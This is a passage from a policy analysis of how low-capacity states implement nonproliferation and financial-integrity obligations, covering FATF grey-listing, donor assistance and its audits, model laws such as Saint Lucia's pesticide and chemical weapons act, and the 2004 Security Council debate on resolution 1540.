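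The comparison with Congo is a little unfair, because Vietnam has twice as many headings in its plan and a much larger financial sector. Still, a shortage of officials probably doesn't explain Vietnam's three years of slow progress. Listing may have put too little economic pressure on Vietnam. Morse's mechanism depends on banks and investors pulling back, and companies with factories in Vietnam have good reasons to stay.

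### Do the gains last?

Eleven of the 22 jurisdictions on the list in June 2026 had been on it before. The table shows six of them.

| | Left the list | Listed again |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | February 2014 | June 2023 |
| Kenya | June 2014 | February 2024 |
| Nepal | June 2014 | February 2025 |
| Angola | February 2016 | October 2024 |
| Papua New Guinea | June 2016 | February 2026 |
| Laos | June 2017 | February 2025 |

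The other five are Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Iraq, Kuwait and Venezuela. Algeria and Namibia also left the list for the second time, in June 2026.

This is a bad record for a process meant to produce lasting reform, but it doesn't prove that the gains disappeared. The FATF's earlier evaluations dealt mostly with laws, while the later ones also tested results, so a country could have kept everything it gained in 2014 and then failed a harder test. The eleven came back after roughly eight to twelve years, following another evaluation, so the dates show little about when, or whether, their systems got worse.

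That excuse is weaker for Papua New Guinea and Vietnam, because both still have to correct basic offences. Politics can also undo reforms. Myanmar was on the grey list when its army seized power in February 2021, and it is now one of three countries on the FATF's high-risk list, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026).

Ratings before and after listing are also inconclusive. Burkina Faso and the Cayman Islands were both on the list in February 2021. By January 2025 Burkina Faso's ratings for laws had barely improved, while the Cayman Islands had caught up completely. Mauritania's ratings rose sharply without a listing. Burkina Faso's ratings may not reflect its main changes, because action plans mostly require results, which the FATF rarely rates again between evaluations.

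### More staff, or more paperwork?

Supporters of grey-listing can point to the agencies that received money. Namibia, listed in February 2024, gave its financial intelligence unit more people and funds, trained investigators, and left the list 28 months later. Monaco completed a programme to staff its financial intelligence unit and gave its investigating judges and prosecutors more resources. Monaco could have afforded this at any time, so the listing very probably changed its priorities. But these accounts come from the FATF, which agrees each country's plan and decides when it is complete.

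Critics argue that listing diverts scarce officials to satisfying assessors. Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues, whose work Lagarda and Verastegui review, think it can trap developing economies in cycles of superficial compliance while harming them economically. The FATF held eleven plenaries between listing Congo and deciding that its plan was substantially complete, so Congolese officials may have had to prepare up to eleven progress reports. In a small agency, writing those reports often takes staff away from analysing bank data.

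Listing may also reduce the money available for building capacity. Lagarda and Verastegui cite research by De Koker and colleagues that associates listing with lower development aid and less lending from multilateral banks. If listing causes these cuts, the countries that most need outside help will find it harder to pay for their action plans.

South Sudan fits the critics' view best. The FATF listed it in June 2021, and five years later it had made "limited progress", missed every deadline and still not finished setting up its financial intelligence unit. Haiti has done somewhat better. The FATF credits it with continued progress despite its security crisis, but Haiti has also missed all its deadlines. A finance minister can shift funds to a neglected agency only if the government has money to reallocate.

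Comparing listed with unlisted countries can't easily show which side is right, because the FATF lists countries with weak systems. Without listing, those countries might still have done badly, which makes listing look harmful, or recovered from an unusually bad period, which makes it look helpful. Governments that respond quickly to the threat of listing, as Mauritania may have done, never reach the list, so the most successful cases of pressure are counted as unlisted. Studying only countries that have left the list is no better, because the FATF removes them only after deciding that they have improved.

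The 2024 reform may allow a fairer test. Researchers could compare countries whose financial sectors are just above $10 billion with those just below it, choosing countries with similarly poor evaluations and leaving out FATF members, rich countries and the least developed. Few countries will fit these criteria, and the first useful results are years away.

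## What do donor assistance programmes achieve?

Foreign donors have given some low-capacity states their first radiation detectors and their first trained border officers. Donors mostly publish the number of people they trained, which makes it hard to find out whether those officers have stopped anything. Auditors have looked most closely at American detection equipment and found serious problems with how governments installed and maintained it.

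### Who offers help

The best-known national programme is the US State Department's Export Control and Related Border Security programme (EXBS). According to the White House budget office's page *Export Control and Related Border Security*, EXBS trains border officers, police and prosecutors, equips ports to screen suspicious cargo, helps governments set up licensing authorities and explains the rules to exporters. In the 2010s it had roughly $60 million a year for dozens of countries, or about $1 million each on average.

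The EU's Partner-to-Partner programme works on similar problems, mostly by sending European licensing and customs officials to advise their counterparts abroad.

The UN Counter-Terrorism Centre (UNCCT), founded with funding from Saudi Arabia, is the main training arm of the UN Office of Counter-Terrorism. From July to September 2025 it ran 25 training activities for 2,299 people and supported 86 states, according to UNCCT's *Quarterly Report* (2025). The centre received $16.1 million in contributions in the first nine months of that year, about half of what the office raised.

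| Contributor to UNCCT | January–September 2025 | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | $8.1 million | Border security in West Africa |
| Iraq | $3.1 million | The UN office in Baghdad |
| Canada | $2.9 million | Countering improvised bombs in East Africa |
| All others | $2.0 million | Various, including an early-warning network in Central Asia |

Iraq was the second-largest contributor, and it was paying mainly for help to itself. Most low-capacity states could not do that.

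Even the largest contribution is small relative to the work it has to fund. Germany gave $7.6 million to the second phase of a border programme in West Africa, which began by assessing seven countries and made more than 900 recommendations. That is about $8,500 per recommendation, enough for a training course but probably not for a reliable electricity supply at a remote border crossing, which CTED said some West African posts needed.

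The 1540 Committee has no aid budget. It passes requests for help to governments and organisations that might pay for it.

### From template to delivery

Suppose the hypothetical island wants to control goods that change ships in its port. Its foreign ministry fills in the committee's assistance template. UNICRI (2024) lists types of help that follow the paragraphs of resolution 1540, so the ministry can ask for help with border policing, brokering, transshipment or several other duties. The committee circulates the request, and the island waits for a provider to reply.

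If one does, the island must write a second, more detailed proposal. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, found that each donor typically has its own requirements, often with complex technical criteria. A donor may ask how many officers the port employs, what powers they have and who will maintain the equipment. The island needs help partly because nobody there has time to answer such questions. The donor hires trainers or buys equipment only after the two sides agree.

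The 1540 Committee received 38 requests for assistance from 35 states between 2016 and 2022, or about six a year. It received five in the year to October 2025, while 46 states and 20 organisations were offering help (1540 Committee, 2025), or about 13 possible providers for each new request.

Many requests for assistance still go unanswered. The committee has written to 11 states whose requests predate 2022, presumably to ask whether they still wanted the help. By then, some of the officials who needed the training will have changed jobs.

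The committee blames part of the problem on vague requests. According to the Stimson Center, it found that many governments could describe their needs only in general terms. A donor can't estimate the cost of a request for "training and equipment". In November 2024 the committee revised its procedure to share requests and process replies faster, which should shorten the wait but won't help a ministry that can't specify what it needs.

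### Why so few states ask

Governments can seek help directly from donors. Costa Rica received German funding for a workshop on its national plan, and officials from nine countries attended an Indian course in February 2026. The five requests to the committee are therefore a poor measure of how much help states want or receive.

Seema Gahlaut's *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540 Implementation* (2019) describes obstacles inside recipient governments. Gahlaut has helped to train more than 2,000 officials from about 60 countries, so the account is well informed, though it comes from someone who works in assistance. A country's diplomats in New York often have no working contact with its customs service or licensing ministry. Foreign ministries control access to outside help, but other agencies may distrust them. In some countries, officials call the foreign ministry's "Americas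 Division" "America's Division", implying that it serves the United States.

Many governments also have agencies that protect their own authority and won't share information. A donor that came to teach licensing may have to spend its time persuading customs and the trade ministry to talk to each other. This work is necessary, but it delays the project and leaves the donor with few results to report to its own treasury.

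Better matching would make no difference to other governments. Gahlaut reports officials tacitly admitting that they raise legal objections to resolution 1540 when their leaders don't want to act. In states at war or without basic laws on security, the resolution has almost nothing to do with the problems officials face each day. Gahlaut's proposals are meant for states that are willing to act but lack the means, and nobody has published a count of such states.

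### What auditors found

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined American donations of radiation detectors several times. In 2002, representatives of 17 recipient countries told GAO that the United States had provided equipment and training they needed. Recipients have a reason to be polite about a donor, but some of these countries would otherwise have had no detectors at their borders, so for them the aid was a real gain.

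GAO also found serious problems with installing, using and maintaining the detectors. In one country, such problems affected about half of the fixed monitors it had received. According to GAO, six American agencies were giving help without an overall plan. The Departments of Energy, State and Defense each equipped border crossings differently, which left some countries' crossings more vulnerable to nuclear smuggling.

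Four years later, GAO's *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2006) again reported problems with maintenance and coordination, and this time with corruption too. Because a bribed border officer can ignore an alarm, the agencies planned to send alarms to several levels of supervision at once. Some sites lacked the infrastructure to support the equipment. GAO told Congress that the State Department, which was supposed to coordinate the programmes, had no complete list of the detectors the United States had donated. Without one, the department could hardly know how many still worked. The State and Energy departments accepted GAO's five recommendations on these problems.

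*Export Control Assistance*, an assessment from the George W. Bush White House, was more positive about EXBS, giving it the highest available rating, "Effective". Both verdicts can be right, because GAO examined detectors from several agencies, while the White House rated one programme that also helps with laws and licensing. But the White House was assessing part of its own administration, whereas GAO is independent of the departments it audits.

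GAO's audits are also of limited use for judging export controls. A radiation monitor would not have detected the vacuum pumps on the island or the centrifuge parts on the BBC China, because neither gives off radiation.

### Counting people or counting results

UNCCT's quarterly figures measure outputs, meaning what the programme itself did. The centre goes slightly further in its account of one workshop, reporting that 20 Iraqi judges learned more about how other countries prosecute and sentence members of Islamic State. It did not report whether trials were better run as a result, which would be the outcome.

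For export controls, the outcomes that matter include licences refused, shipments seized and smugglers convicted. These are harder to count and can also mislead. Officers at a port may seize more goods because they have improved or because more smugglers are using the port. Good controls can reduce seizures by sending smugglers elsewhere. Many seizures begin with foreign intelligence, as at Taranto, so a donor can't take credit for a seizure just because it trained the officers who opened the container.

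Test shipments would avoid some of these problems. A year after the training course, a donor could arrange with a senior minister to send a suspicious-looking but harmless crate through the port and see whether anyone stops it. Researchers who posed as customers of company-formation firms learned more about compliance than they could have from a survey of the firms' training records. A failed test would embarrass both the donor and the recipient, which may be why such tests are not a standard part of assistance.

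Worldwide, progress has been modest after years of assistance. In 2021, seventeen years after resolution 1540, more than half of all countries still had no comprehensive export control legislation. The share might have been higher without assistance, but no one can say by how much.

### Malaysia and Liberia

Malaysian officials use the country's control system and now approve about 3,000 permits a year, though very few for transshipment. The United States, Japan and the European Union have all helped to train these officials.

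Foreign training was only one cause. The Khan affair had embarrassed the government, and Malaysia had factories whose foreign suppliers and customers cared about export controls. Malaysia could also pay its own licensing staff once the trainers left. Its experience suggests that training works well where a government already has a reason to act and the money to continue the work. It is weaker evidence of what the same training would do in a poor state that has neither.

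Outside help produced Liberia's first report to the 1540 Committee in 2013, but Liberia had sent no further report by April 2026. That month, a UN official in Monrovia handed out reporting templates and discussed a possible revision of the 2013 report and updates to the country's points of contact, according to UNODA.

Liberia had good reason to neglect the report, because Ebola reached the country in 2014 and killed nearly 5,000 people there. The gap in reporting also doesn't prove that Liberia's controls got worse. But the earlier effort had produced one document and no routine for updating it, so the UN had to start again with the basic forms.

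### Trained people leave

In one quarter of 2026, more than a dozen states sent the UN new or updated points of contact for resolution 1540. At that pace, the full list of 157 would change roughly every three years, although some updates may only correct a title or an address. The committee's course for these contacts resumed in 2024 after a two-year break, with one held in Addis Ababa that November and another planned in Panama for December 2025. Many contacts will probably leave the post before a course is held in their region.

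Trained officials leave because their ministries rotate them, as in Malaysia, or because banks pay better. Donors can limit the loss of expertise by training local instructors or by putting material online, where replacements can find it. UNODA's online course, updated in May 2026 with Spanish funding, has had nearly 2,000 users since 2019, but some were academics or members of the public. Completing the course also doesn't give anyone the authority to open a container.

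A donor can buy a scanner in one year, but as the equipment ages the recipient needs money for parts, repairs and electricity every year after that. The US Megaports Initiative, which began in 2003, tried to plan for these costs by giving partner ports maintenance and technical help as well as detectors. By August 2012 it had completed 42 of 100 planned ports and spent about $850 million, according to GAO's *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2012). The administration then proposed to cut the initiative's budget by about 85% and concentrate on keeping the existing ports running.

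Short projects make these problems worse. UNCCT launched the second phase of its early-warning network for Central Asia in July 2025 with money that ran only until February 2026. Gahlaut explains that donors keep projects short because the people running them need visible milestones to persuade their own governments to continue. A workshop provides a milestone within months, while a licensing office that can tell a genuine buyer from a front company may take ten years to develop.

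### Too many donors in some places

When several donors choose the same country, they compete for the same few officials. Gahlaut heard officials joke that some of their colleagues were "professional attendees at nonproliferation training programs". Officials who attend a course are away from the port, and a small service may have nobody to cover for them. Other countries get little because donors favour the places that matter to them and often attach conditions even to money they give through the UN.

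The Stimson Center created a searchable assistance database, which by 2020 had more than 1,400 entries and over 90 funding or implementing partners. States can now search the Global Partnership's *1540 Assistance Support Initiative Database* by region and type of help, and donors can use it to check what others have already done. The Global Partnership is a group of 31 donor members that grew out of a G8 programme to secure weapons materials in the former Soviet Union. In its early years, the countries that needed help were also members, and some projects first paid to improve those countries' ability to write and manage proposals. The Stimson Center found no equivalent for the much larger number of countries that need help today.

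A catalogue of available assistance has not solved the problem of matching requests to offers. In 2021 the Stimson Center's *Assistance Support Initiative* still described formal requests going unmatched despite hundreds of activities on offer. Organisers also keep trying to coordinate in person. Between February and May 2026, the Organization of American States, UNODA and the EU programme held four meetings between them on avoiding duplication or sharing costs. At the first, participants reviewed the pending requests from Latin America and the Caribbean.

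### After the aid cuts

The United States froze most of its foreign aid in January 2025 and closed its development agency, USAID, that July. Most of USAID's money went to health, food and development rather than export controls, but the cuts hit many low-capacity states that also have to enforce those controls. A finance ministry that has to replace lost money for clinics will have less to spend on customs inspectors.

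Funding for security assistance has also come under pressure. In March 2026 UN bodies working on resolution 1540 met to discuss sharing costs in what UNODA called an "increasingly constrained and competitive funding environment". In June UNODA was still looking for partners and money for three projects. One would train officials in small island states. Another would continue the work of its coordinator for Asia and the Pacific, whose job includes explaining the resolution to governments there. The third is an AI tool to help officials identify controlled goods, which could be very useful to an island with no engineer who can tell whether a pump is controlled.

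UNCCT's dependence on a few contributors is another risk. Without Germany, contributions to UNCCT for the first nine months of 2025 would have been half as large, and the West African border programme would have lost nearly all of its new money.

India is one of the newer providers of assistance. In February 2026 its government and UNODA held their second annual course on resolution 1540 and strategic trade controls, at India's customs academy in Palasamudram. More than 20 officials came from Brunei, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Mauritius, Mongolia, Namibia, Nigeria, Tanzania and Vietnam. Over four days they heard from Indian customs officers, the trade directorate, the authorities for chemical weapons and biotechnology, and companies that have to follow the trade controls.

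Indian officials have run controls in a large developing country, so their advice may suit Kenya or Nigeria better than advice from a small, rich European state. Namibia and Tanzania are also sensible choices, given their past dealings with North Korea. But the course took only two or three people from each country. If each participant has a one-in-four chance of changing jobs in any year, a country that sent two has about a one-in-three chance that both will have changed jobs within three years.

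## Can model laws make up for a lack of legal drafters?

Model laws can save a small ministry months of work, but a shortage of drafters is rarely the main reason a law fails to pass. In July 2025, 27 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had not reported any law to carry it out, yet 25 of them had a draft, according to the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025). A model law also leaves the hardest choices to the government, such as which office will run the system.

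### Checklists, guides and model laws

A model law is written as a statute, with numbered sections that a government can copy or change, while a checklist only names what the law must cover. The 1540 matrices are checklists, and so are the OPCW's seven "initial measures", which every member of the Chemical Weapons Convention must adopt even if it has no chemical industry. The seven measures are definitions, prohibitions, penalties, controls on chemicals, jurisdiction over citizens abroad, a power to issue regulations, and a national authority.

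A guide explains the choices but leaves the wording to the state. The Chaudfontaine Group (2026), a think tank on trade controls, has revised one such method, which takes drafters through why a state wants controls, what it will control, who will run them and how. Tailored drafting help, in which foreign experts work with a country's officials on its own text, takes much longer. By late 2024, EU and American programmes had held seven workshops on Vietnam's draft law on weapons of mass destruction, according to UNICRI's *Domestic Controls* (2024). The same two programmes helped Moldova pass a trade control law that also meets EU requirements.

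The chemical weapons templates are among the most complete. The 1540 Committee's *Experience shared for the implementation of Security Council resolution 1540 (2004)* (2008) lists a model decree for setting up a national authority, model provisions for a penal code, and a kit with a commentary on each section. It also lists a model act on biological weapons that the Red Cross wrote for common-law countries. The committee does not endorse any of these texts.

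VERTIC, a London charity, helps governments write laws for arms treaties. Its *National Implementation Measures* explains that members of the chemical weapons treaty need both criminal law and rules for legitimate users of chemicals. VERTIC's kit on biological weapons follows the same approach, with a sample act that covers crimes, laboratory security and transfers of dangerous organisms. VERTIC also has a similar kit for nuclear security.

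In 2009, the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, the IMF and the Commonwealth Secretariat published model provisions on money laundering and terrorist financing for common-law countries. They cover the offences, customer checks, the financial intelligence unit and the confiscation of criminal property. The UN office and the IMF have a separate model for civil-law countries, because courts and prosecutors work differently there.

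For export controls, the 1540 Committee chose to write a voluntary guide, which it announced in September 2025 in all six UN languages, according to its *What's New?* (2025). The guide deals with paragraph 3(d) of resolution 1540, which covers export, transit, transshipment and re-export. The duty to combat illicit brokering falls outside the guide's stated subject because it is in paragraph 3(c), as the Committee's *Frequently Asked Questions on Resolution 1540 (2004)* shows. The Committee has also agreed to give states examples of real laws from different regions and legal systems. A drafter may find these more useful than a model, because a parliament has already passed them and officials there can explain what went wrong.

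### What a copied brokering clause leaves open

The hypothetical island could copy a definition of brokering from a regulation of the European Union (2025) in an afternoon. The definition covers arranging the sale of goods between two foreign countries, and buying goods in one foreign country to send to another. It fits much of what B.S.A. Tahir did for the Khan network from Dubai.

The cabinet then has to choose an agency. Customs is the obvious choice for goods in transit, but its officers would never see a crate that a broker moved between two other countries. The evidence would be in emails and bank transfers, which the police or the financial intelligence unit could find more easily. However, neither is likely to have anyone who can recognise a controlled pump.

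The island must also set penalties that can deter a broker without being out of proportion to its penalties for other crimes. Enforcement involves many smaller decisions too, as Kenya's bill on strategic goods shows. The clauses listed in Mzalendo's *The Strategic Goods Control Bill, 2026* (2026) cover entering premises without a warrant, forfeiting goods when nobody is prosecuted, paying to store seized goods, and appealing against official decisions. Under the bill, a trader whose goods were seized could not recover damages. Another country's constitution might not allow that, or might require a warrant for every search.

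The island's act also needs a control list. *Elaborating a Strategic Trade System of Dual-Use Items* (Michel, Paile-Calvo and Vella, 2024) describes the EU's list as the de facto international standard, which many countries outside the EU have adopted. If the island prints the list in its act, parliament may have to amend the act whenever the list changes. If the act refers to the EU list "as amended", updates apply automatically, but officials in Brussels will then decide what is a crime on the island, and its courts may object.

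The chemical weapons treaty shows how slowly national laws can be updated. Its members agreed in 2019 to add chemicals to the most tightly controlled of its three lists, and the change took effect in June 2020. Five years later, only 82 of the 193 members had it in force in national law. Another 12 were working on it, and the other 99 had either not made the change or not told the OPCW about it. Some countries attach the treaty's lists to an act, some attach them to regulations or include them in a national control list, and others refer to the treaty. The method a model law uses can therefore affect whether parliament has to amend the act each time the lists change.

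Finally, the clause has to fit the island's criminal law. The drafter must decide whether a broker has to know what the goods are for, or whether good reason to suspect is enough. The offence may also need to cover citizens who make deals abroad. The penal code probably has general rules on both points, and a copied clause can contradict them. Some members of the chemical weapons treaty told the OPCW that they could not insert all the treaty's definitions into their laws, because of their drafting style or because the offences belong in a general penal code.

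### Who has passed the laws?

The table gives the OPCW's figures for 31 July 2025, based mostly on what governments report.

| Region | Members | Law covers all initial measures | Covers some | No law reported | 2020 list change in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 52 | 25 | 11 | 16 | 13 |
| Asia | 56 | 38 | 11 | 7 | 19 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 33 | 18 | 11 | 4 | 17 |
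| Western Europe and others | 29 | 26 | 3 | 0 | 21 |
| World | 193 | 130 | 36 | 27 | 82 |

In 2013, 107 members had laws covering all the initial measures, and the total has since risen by about two a year. At that pace, the 63 members still without such laws would all have them by the late 2050s. The initial measures are only a minimum. In a statement published by the OPCW (2025), VERTIC and a partner organisation urged members to add further controls on trade, chemical security and research with both civilian and military uses.

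The OPCW gives several reasons for the delays. Some governments have more pressing business, or elections bring in ministers who have never heard of the treaty. In other countries the agencies involved disagree, or the official who was following the bill moves to another job. Only "a few" countries report that they lack the expertise to write the law. The Gambia, Niger and Somalia have abandoned outdated drafts and plan to start again.

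Still, many of the 25 drafts may exist because the OPCW supplied model texts and reviewed what governments wrote, as it did for six members in the latest year. Templates may have solved much of the drafting problem but not the political one. The OPCW now works on the political problem too. During the year, it hosted four decision-makers from one country to explain why the law mattered and how to argue for a bill.

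Limited capacity does not fully explain which states lag behind. Burundi, Mali and the Central African Republic have laws covering all the initial measures, even though Mali has never sent a report on resolution 1540. Iceland's law covers only some of the measures, and Barbados has reported no law. A model law can evidently bring a very poor state's legislation up to the standard.

Eight of the eleven ASEAN members have chemical weapons laws that cover all the initial measures, and the other three have partial ones. Only six have export control laws, according to UNODA. One likely reason is that the chemical weapons treaty gives drafters agreed definitions and lists, while export controls have no accepted global design. The lack of a template is only part of the explanation, because a general export control law also affects far more businesses, and ASEAN states chose to join the chemical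 weapons treaty. ASEAN is preparing a leaders' declaration on trade controls, which might increase political support for these laws.

### Saint Lucia's pesticide law

Saint Lucia, a Caribbean island state of roughly 180,000 people, used a model law to cover farm chemicals and chemical weapons in one act. The OPCW held a workshop there in 1998, then worked on the model with the Organisation of Eastern Caribbean States (OECS), a group of small islands. By May 2000 they had drafts of the act and of regulations on registration, licensing and permits. Saint Lucia's version took effect on 27 August 2001, according to the Attorney General's Chambers of Saint Lucia (2001). An OECS official quoted in the OPCW's *Establishing a Universal Chemical Weapons Ban in the Caribbean* said the OPCW had accepted the act as a model for other countries.

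Under the *Revised Laws of Saint Lucia (2023)*, published by the Attorney General's Chambers, one board regulates pesticides and also serves as the national authority for the chemical weapons treaty. Combining the roles made practical sense because an island with few chemists and many banana farms is unlikely to staff a separate office for the treaty.

It also created a drafting problem, because "toxic chemicals" means one thing in the act's rules on pesticides and another in the treaty. The text from Saint Lucia's Attorney General's Chambers therefore specifies that the treaty's meaning applies wherever the act defines a chemical weapon. Without that sentence, a defence lawyer could have argued that a chemical weapon had to contain something on the pesticide board's list. A drafter who pasted the treaty's definition into an ordinary pesticide law could easily have missed the conflict.

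The Government of Saint Lucia's *Pesticides and Toxic Chemicals Control Act* (2025) lets the minister issue regulations. This satisfies the OPCW's test, which is whether the power exists, so a government can pass it before issuing any regulations.

The clearest sign that the act is being used is pesticide registration. By 2022 Saint Lucia had one of the highest numbers of registered pesticides in the Caribbean. *Urgent work underway to strengthen Pesticides Regulation in Saint Lucia* (2022), from FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, reports that many of these products were highly hazardous. FAO was working with the board to strengthen regulation, Searchlight (2022) reported, 21 years after the act came into force. The chemical weapons provisions are harder to judge, because a ban on making nerve agents in Saint Lucia may never lead to a case.

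The act also doesn't cover other weapons, because its template was written for one treaty. The United Nations' 1540 matrix for Saint Lucia lists section 26 of the act as the ban on making chemical weapons, but the entry for a law against making biological weapons is blank.

Saint Lucia's neighbours offer a rough test of the model. Of the six independent OECS members, four have laws covering all the OPCW's initial measures, and the other two, Dominica and Antigua and Barbuda, have partial laws. The Caribbean Community's eight other independent members all have larger populations, but only Belize and Suriname have complete laws. Two more have partial laws, and the Bahamas, Barbados, Haiti and Jamaica have reported none. Fourteen countries are too few to prove much, and the four OECS members with complete laws may not all have used the model. Still, the smallest states did better than several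 larger and richer ones, whereas a shortage of drafters alone would produce the opposite result.

### Do copied laws work as well as home-made ones?

One argument for model laws is that they save time. The OECS islands shared the cost of writing one act, which none of them could easily have written alone. Copying is also a normal way to make law. The legal historian Alan Watson argued in *Legal Transplants* (1974) that most legal change comes from borrowing.

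Model laws also make countries' laws more compatible. Many countries will extradite a suspect only if the conduct is a crime in both places, so similar offences make it harder for a smuggler to escape by crossing a border. A shared control list lets customs officers in two ports describe the same pump the same way. Michel and colleagues add that the first state in a region to write a law can shape what its neighbours copy.

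The best-known evidence against copying laws comes from *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect* (2003), by Daniel Berkowitz, Katharina Pistor and Jean-François Richard. They studied 49 countries, most of which had taken their legal systems from abroad, often in the nineteenth century. They measured how well legal institutions worked by combining ratings of the courts, the rule of law, corruption, and the risks that a government would seize property or break contracts.

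Countries that had developed their own law scored better than those that had received foreign law without preparation. Countries also scored better if they had adapted foreign law, as Japan did, or if their people already knew its basic principles, as settlers in Australia did. How a country received its law mattered more than whether the law was originally English, French, German or Scandinavian. This is probably because judges and lawyers who have argued over a rule know what it is for and can apply it to new cases.

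This is only indirect evidence about model security laws. Berkowitz and colleagues measured perceptions of whole legal systems, not whether anyone used a particular statute, and none of the countries they studied was as small as Saint Lucia. Countries that adapted foreign law may also have started with better lawyers and stronger governments, which would have raised their scores whatever they copied. An export control act is also narrower than a civil code, and a foreign definition of a centrifuge part will probably work as well in one country as in another.

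Their finding probably applies more to the parts of a law that depend on local institutions, such as search powers, penalties and the choice of agency. The Philippines, for example, controls what happens to sensitive goods after import, because goods are hard to track among its many islands. A standard export control template would probably have left out these controls. Michel and colleagues warn that even the arguments for having controls cannot be a "copy/paste" from another country. Their manual comes from an EU programme that provides tailored help, so they have some interest in that conclusion, but the Philippine case supports it.

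Local adaptation also gives someone in the country a reason to defend the law. If a consultant drafts the whole bill and leaves, the result may be the paper compliance that Pritchett and colleagues call isomorphic mimicry, or a draft that is abandoned after the next election. A local lawyer who has worked through the template can answer a minister's questions about it, if that lawyer is still in the job when the bill reaches parliament.

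## What happens when the security agenda is set elsewhere?

Governments often accept the duty to carry out resolution 1540 but assign almost nobody to it, because guns, drugs or disease at home seem more urgent. Few openly refuse on the grounds that they had no vote on the resolution. Some programmes try to make weapons controls a higher priority by tying them to things governments already want, such as trade or safer chemicals. This is sensible, but there is little evidence that it changes what happens at borders.

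### "Nothing to proliferate"

The Security Council held an open debate six days before adopting the resolution, at the request of Canada, Mexico, New Zealand, South Africa, Sweden and Switzerland. By then the five permanent members had spent about five months negotiating the text. More than a quarter of the UN's members asked to speak, and the chair allowed each four minutes, according to the record of the UN Security Council's *4950th meeting* (2004).

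The first speaker, from the Philippines, said his country made no such weapons and had "nothing to proliferate", but would have the same obligations as countries that made them. "Those who are bound should be heard," he added. Algeria said the UN Charter gave the Council no mandate to legislate for the world, though it accepted an exception because the threat was urgent. Indonesia insisted that states could take on legal obligations only voluntarily. Pakistan objected to giving oversight to a body in which five nuclear powers hold a veto.

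Nepal, one of the poorest countries to speak, told the UN Security Council that many states might lack the resources for these "tremendous new obligations", and warned the Council against becoming "a world legislature, a world administration and a world court rolled into one". Egypt thought it dangerous to use Chapter VII for problems that governments could not control. South Africa pointed out that controls on dual-use materials could affect hospitals, universities and veterinary clinics, and wanted a list of the items to be controlled.

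The sponsors replied that a treaty would take too long, and Britain doubted that negotiators would reach agreement at all. France said the Council was only setting goals and each state could choose its own penalties and regulations. Switzerland saw this freedom as a defect because it was unclear what "appropriate and effective laws" meant. A government with many lawyers may welcome the freedom, but it gives the hypothetical island's two legal drafters more work.

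The sponsors revised the draft three times and added a reference to disarmament. Pakistan then supported the draft but maintained that the Council "cannot legislate for the world" (Pakistan Mission to the UN, *Security Council Resolution on Non-Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*). The vote was unanimous (United Nations, 2004).

### Did the objectors comply less?

Resentment of the Council's law-making does not seem to explain the implementation gap, because two of the loudest critics still passed laws. Pakistan passed an export control act within five months of the vote, and India, which had asked "who will monitor the monitors?", passed a law on weapons of mass destruction in 2005. Both had other reasons to act, including Pakistan's need to repair its reputation after the Khan affair.

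Most of the states with the widest implementation gaps did not speak in the debate on resolution 1540. None of the eight that have never reported on the resolution asked to speak, and neither did the United Arab Emirates, which took more than three years to pass a law. All nine belonged to the Non-Aligned Movement, for which Malaysia spoke, so they had some representation. Still, a government needs diplomats and lawyers to contest a draft resolution, and the same people help it to comply.

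The dispute over legitimacy may do harm later, inside governments, because an official who doesn't want to spend money on export controls can say that the Security Council imposed them. Gahlaut found officials admitting to much the same tactic. The critics also have a fair complaint about how long the exception has lasted. Egypt, Nigeria and Switzerland wanted a temporary arrangement, and the draft gave the 1540 Committee only six months, but the committee's mandate now runs to 2032.

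### Guns before pumps

The argument about priorities was much less prominent in 2004 than the argument about law-making. Liechtenstein, a very rich country, reminded the Council that most recent large-scale killing had involved "very unsophisticated and widely available weapons". India complained that the reports required by earlier resolutions had created bureaucracy without matching results.

*Resolution 1540 and the African Continental Free Trade Area*, a 2023 policy brief by UNODA and the South African Institute of International Affairs, concludes that African governments face more immediate problems than terrorists with weapons of mass destruction, including small arms, drug trafficking, terrorism and illicit finance. The African Union has blamed gaps in implementation on competing priorities combined with shortages of expertise and money. In the 2022 review, the 1540 Committee had records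 of 27% of the border and export controls required of African states and 24% of the measures for securing materials, both well below the worldwide shares.

The African Union has nevertheless endorsed the resolution several times since 2013, which requires very little of its members. Terrorism is also on the African list, so "the West's agenda" describes resolution 1373 poorly in Mali or Somalia, though it may be a fair description in the Pacific.

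A clash of priorities is hard to classify as either incapacity or unwillingness. Suppose the island's port has ten officers, smuggled pistols kill thirty islanders a year, and the police chief assigns all ten officers to look for guns. The chief chose to do this, but with forty officers might have assigned one to check for vacuum pumps. Most voters, and many security experts if they lived on the island, would agree with the decision.

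The usual reply is that the threat crosses borders. In the 2004 debate, the United States quoted UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan, who had said that terrorism was not only a problem for rich countries and had named Bali, Bombay, Nairobi and Casablanca. Singapore warned that an attack with such weapons could mean "the physical end" of a small state. It also said that Thai police had caught a man trying to sell radioactive caesium in 2003.

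One open port can also undermine controls elsewhere. The Khan network shows this danger is real, but it mostly used busy trading centres with factories and banks. A port that handles a suspicious crate once a decade poses less of a risk in practice than in theory. And if checking that crate mostly benefits other countries, the argument for checking it is at least as much an argument for those countries to pay for the inspector.

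### Making one inspection serve two purposes

The Stimson Center has long argued that weapons controls and development need not compete for the same money. In a letter published by UNICRI, Christina McAllister, who directs a programme at the centre, rejects the "zero-sum" view and uses chemicals as an example. Farms, factories and hospitals need them, but they can also poison people, pollute rivers or supply a weapon-maker. McAllister argues that a government can use its scarce resources better by managing all these risks together.

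A ministry could keep one register of who holds dangerous chemicals and send one inspector to check their storerooms for both leaking and missing drums. The health ministry would have a reason to keep paying that inspector after the security donor leaves. Saint Lucia's pesticide board, which is also its chemical weapons authority, is an early version of this arrangement.

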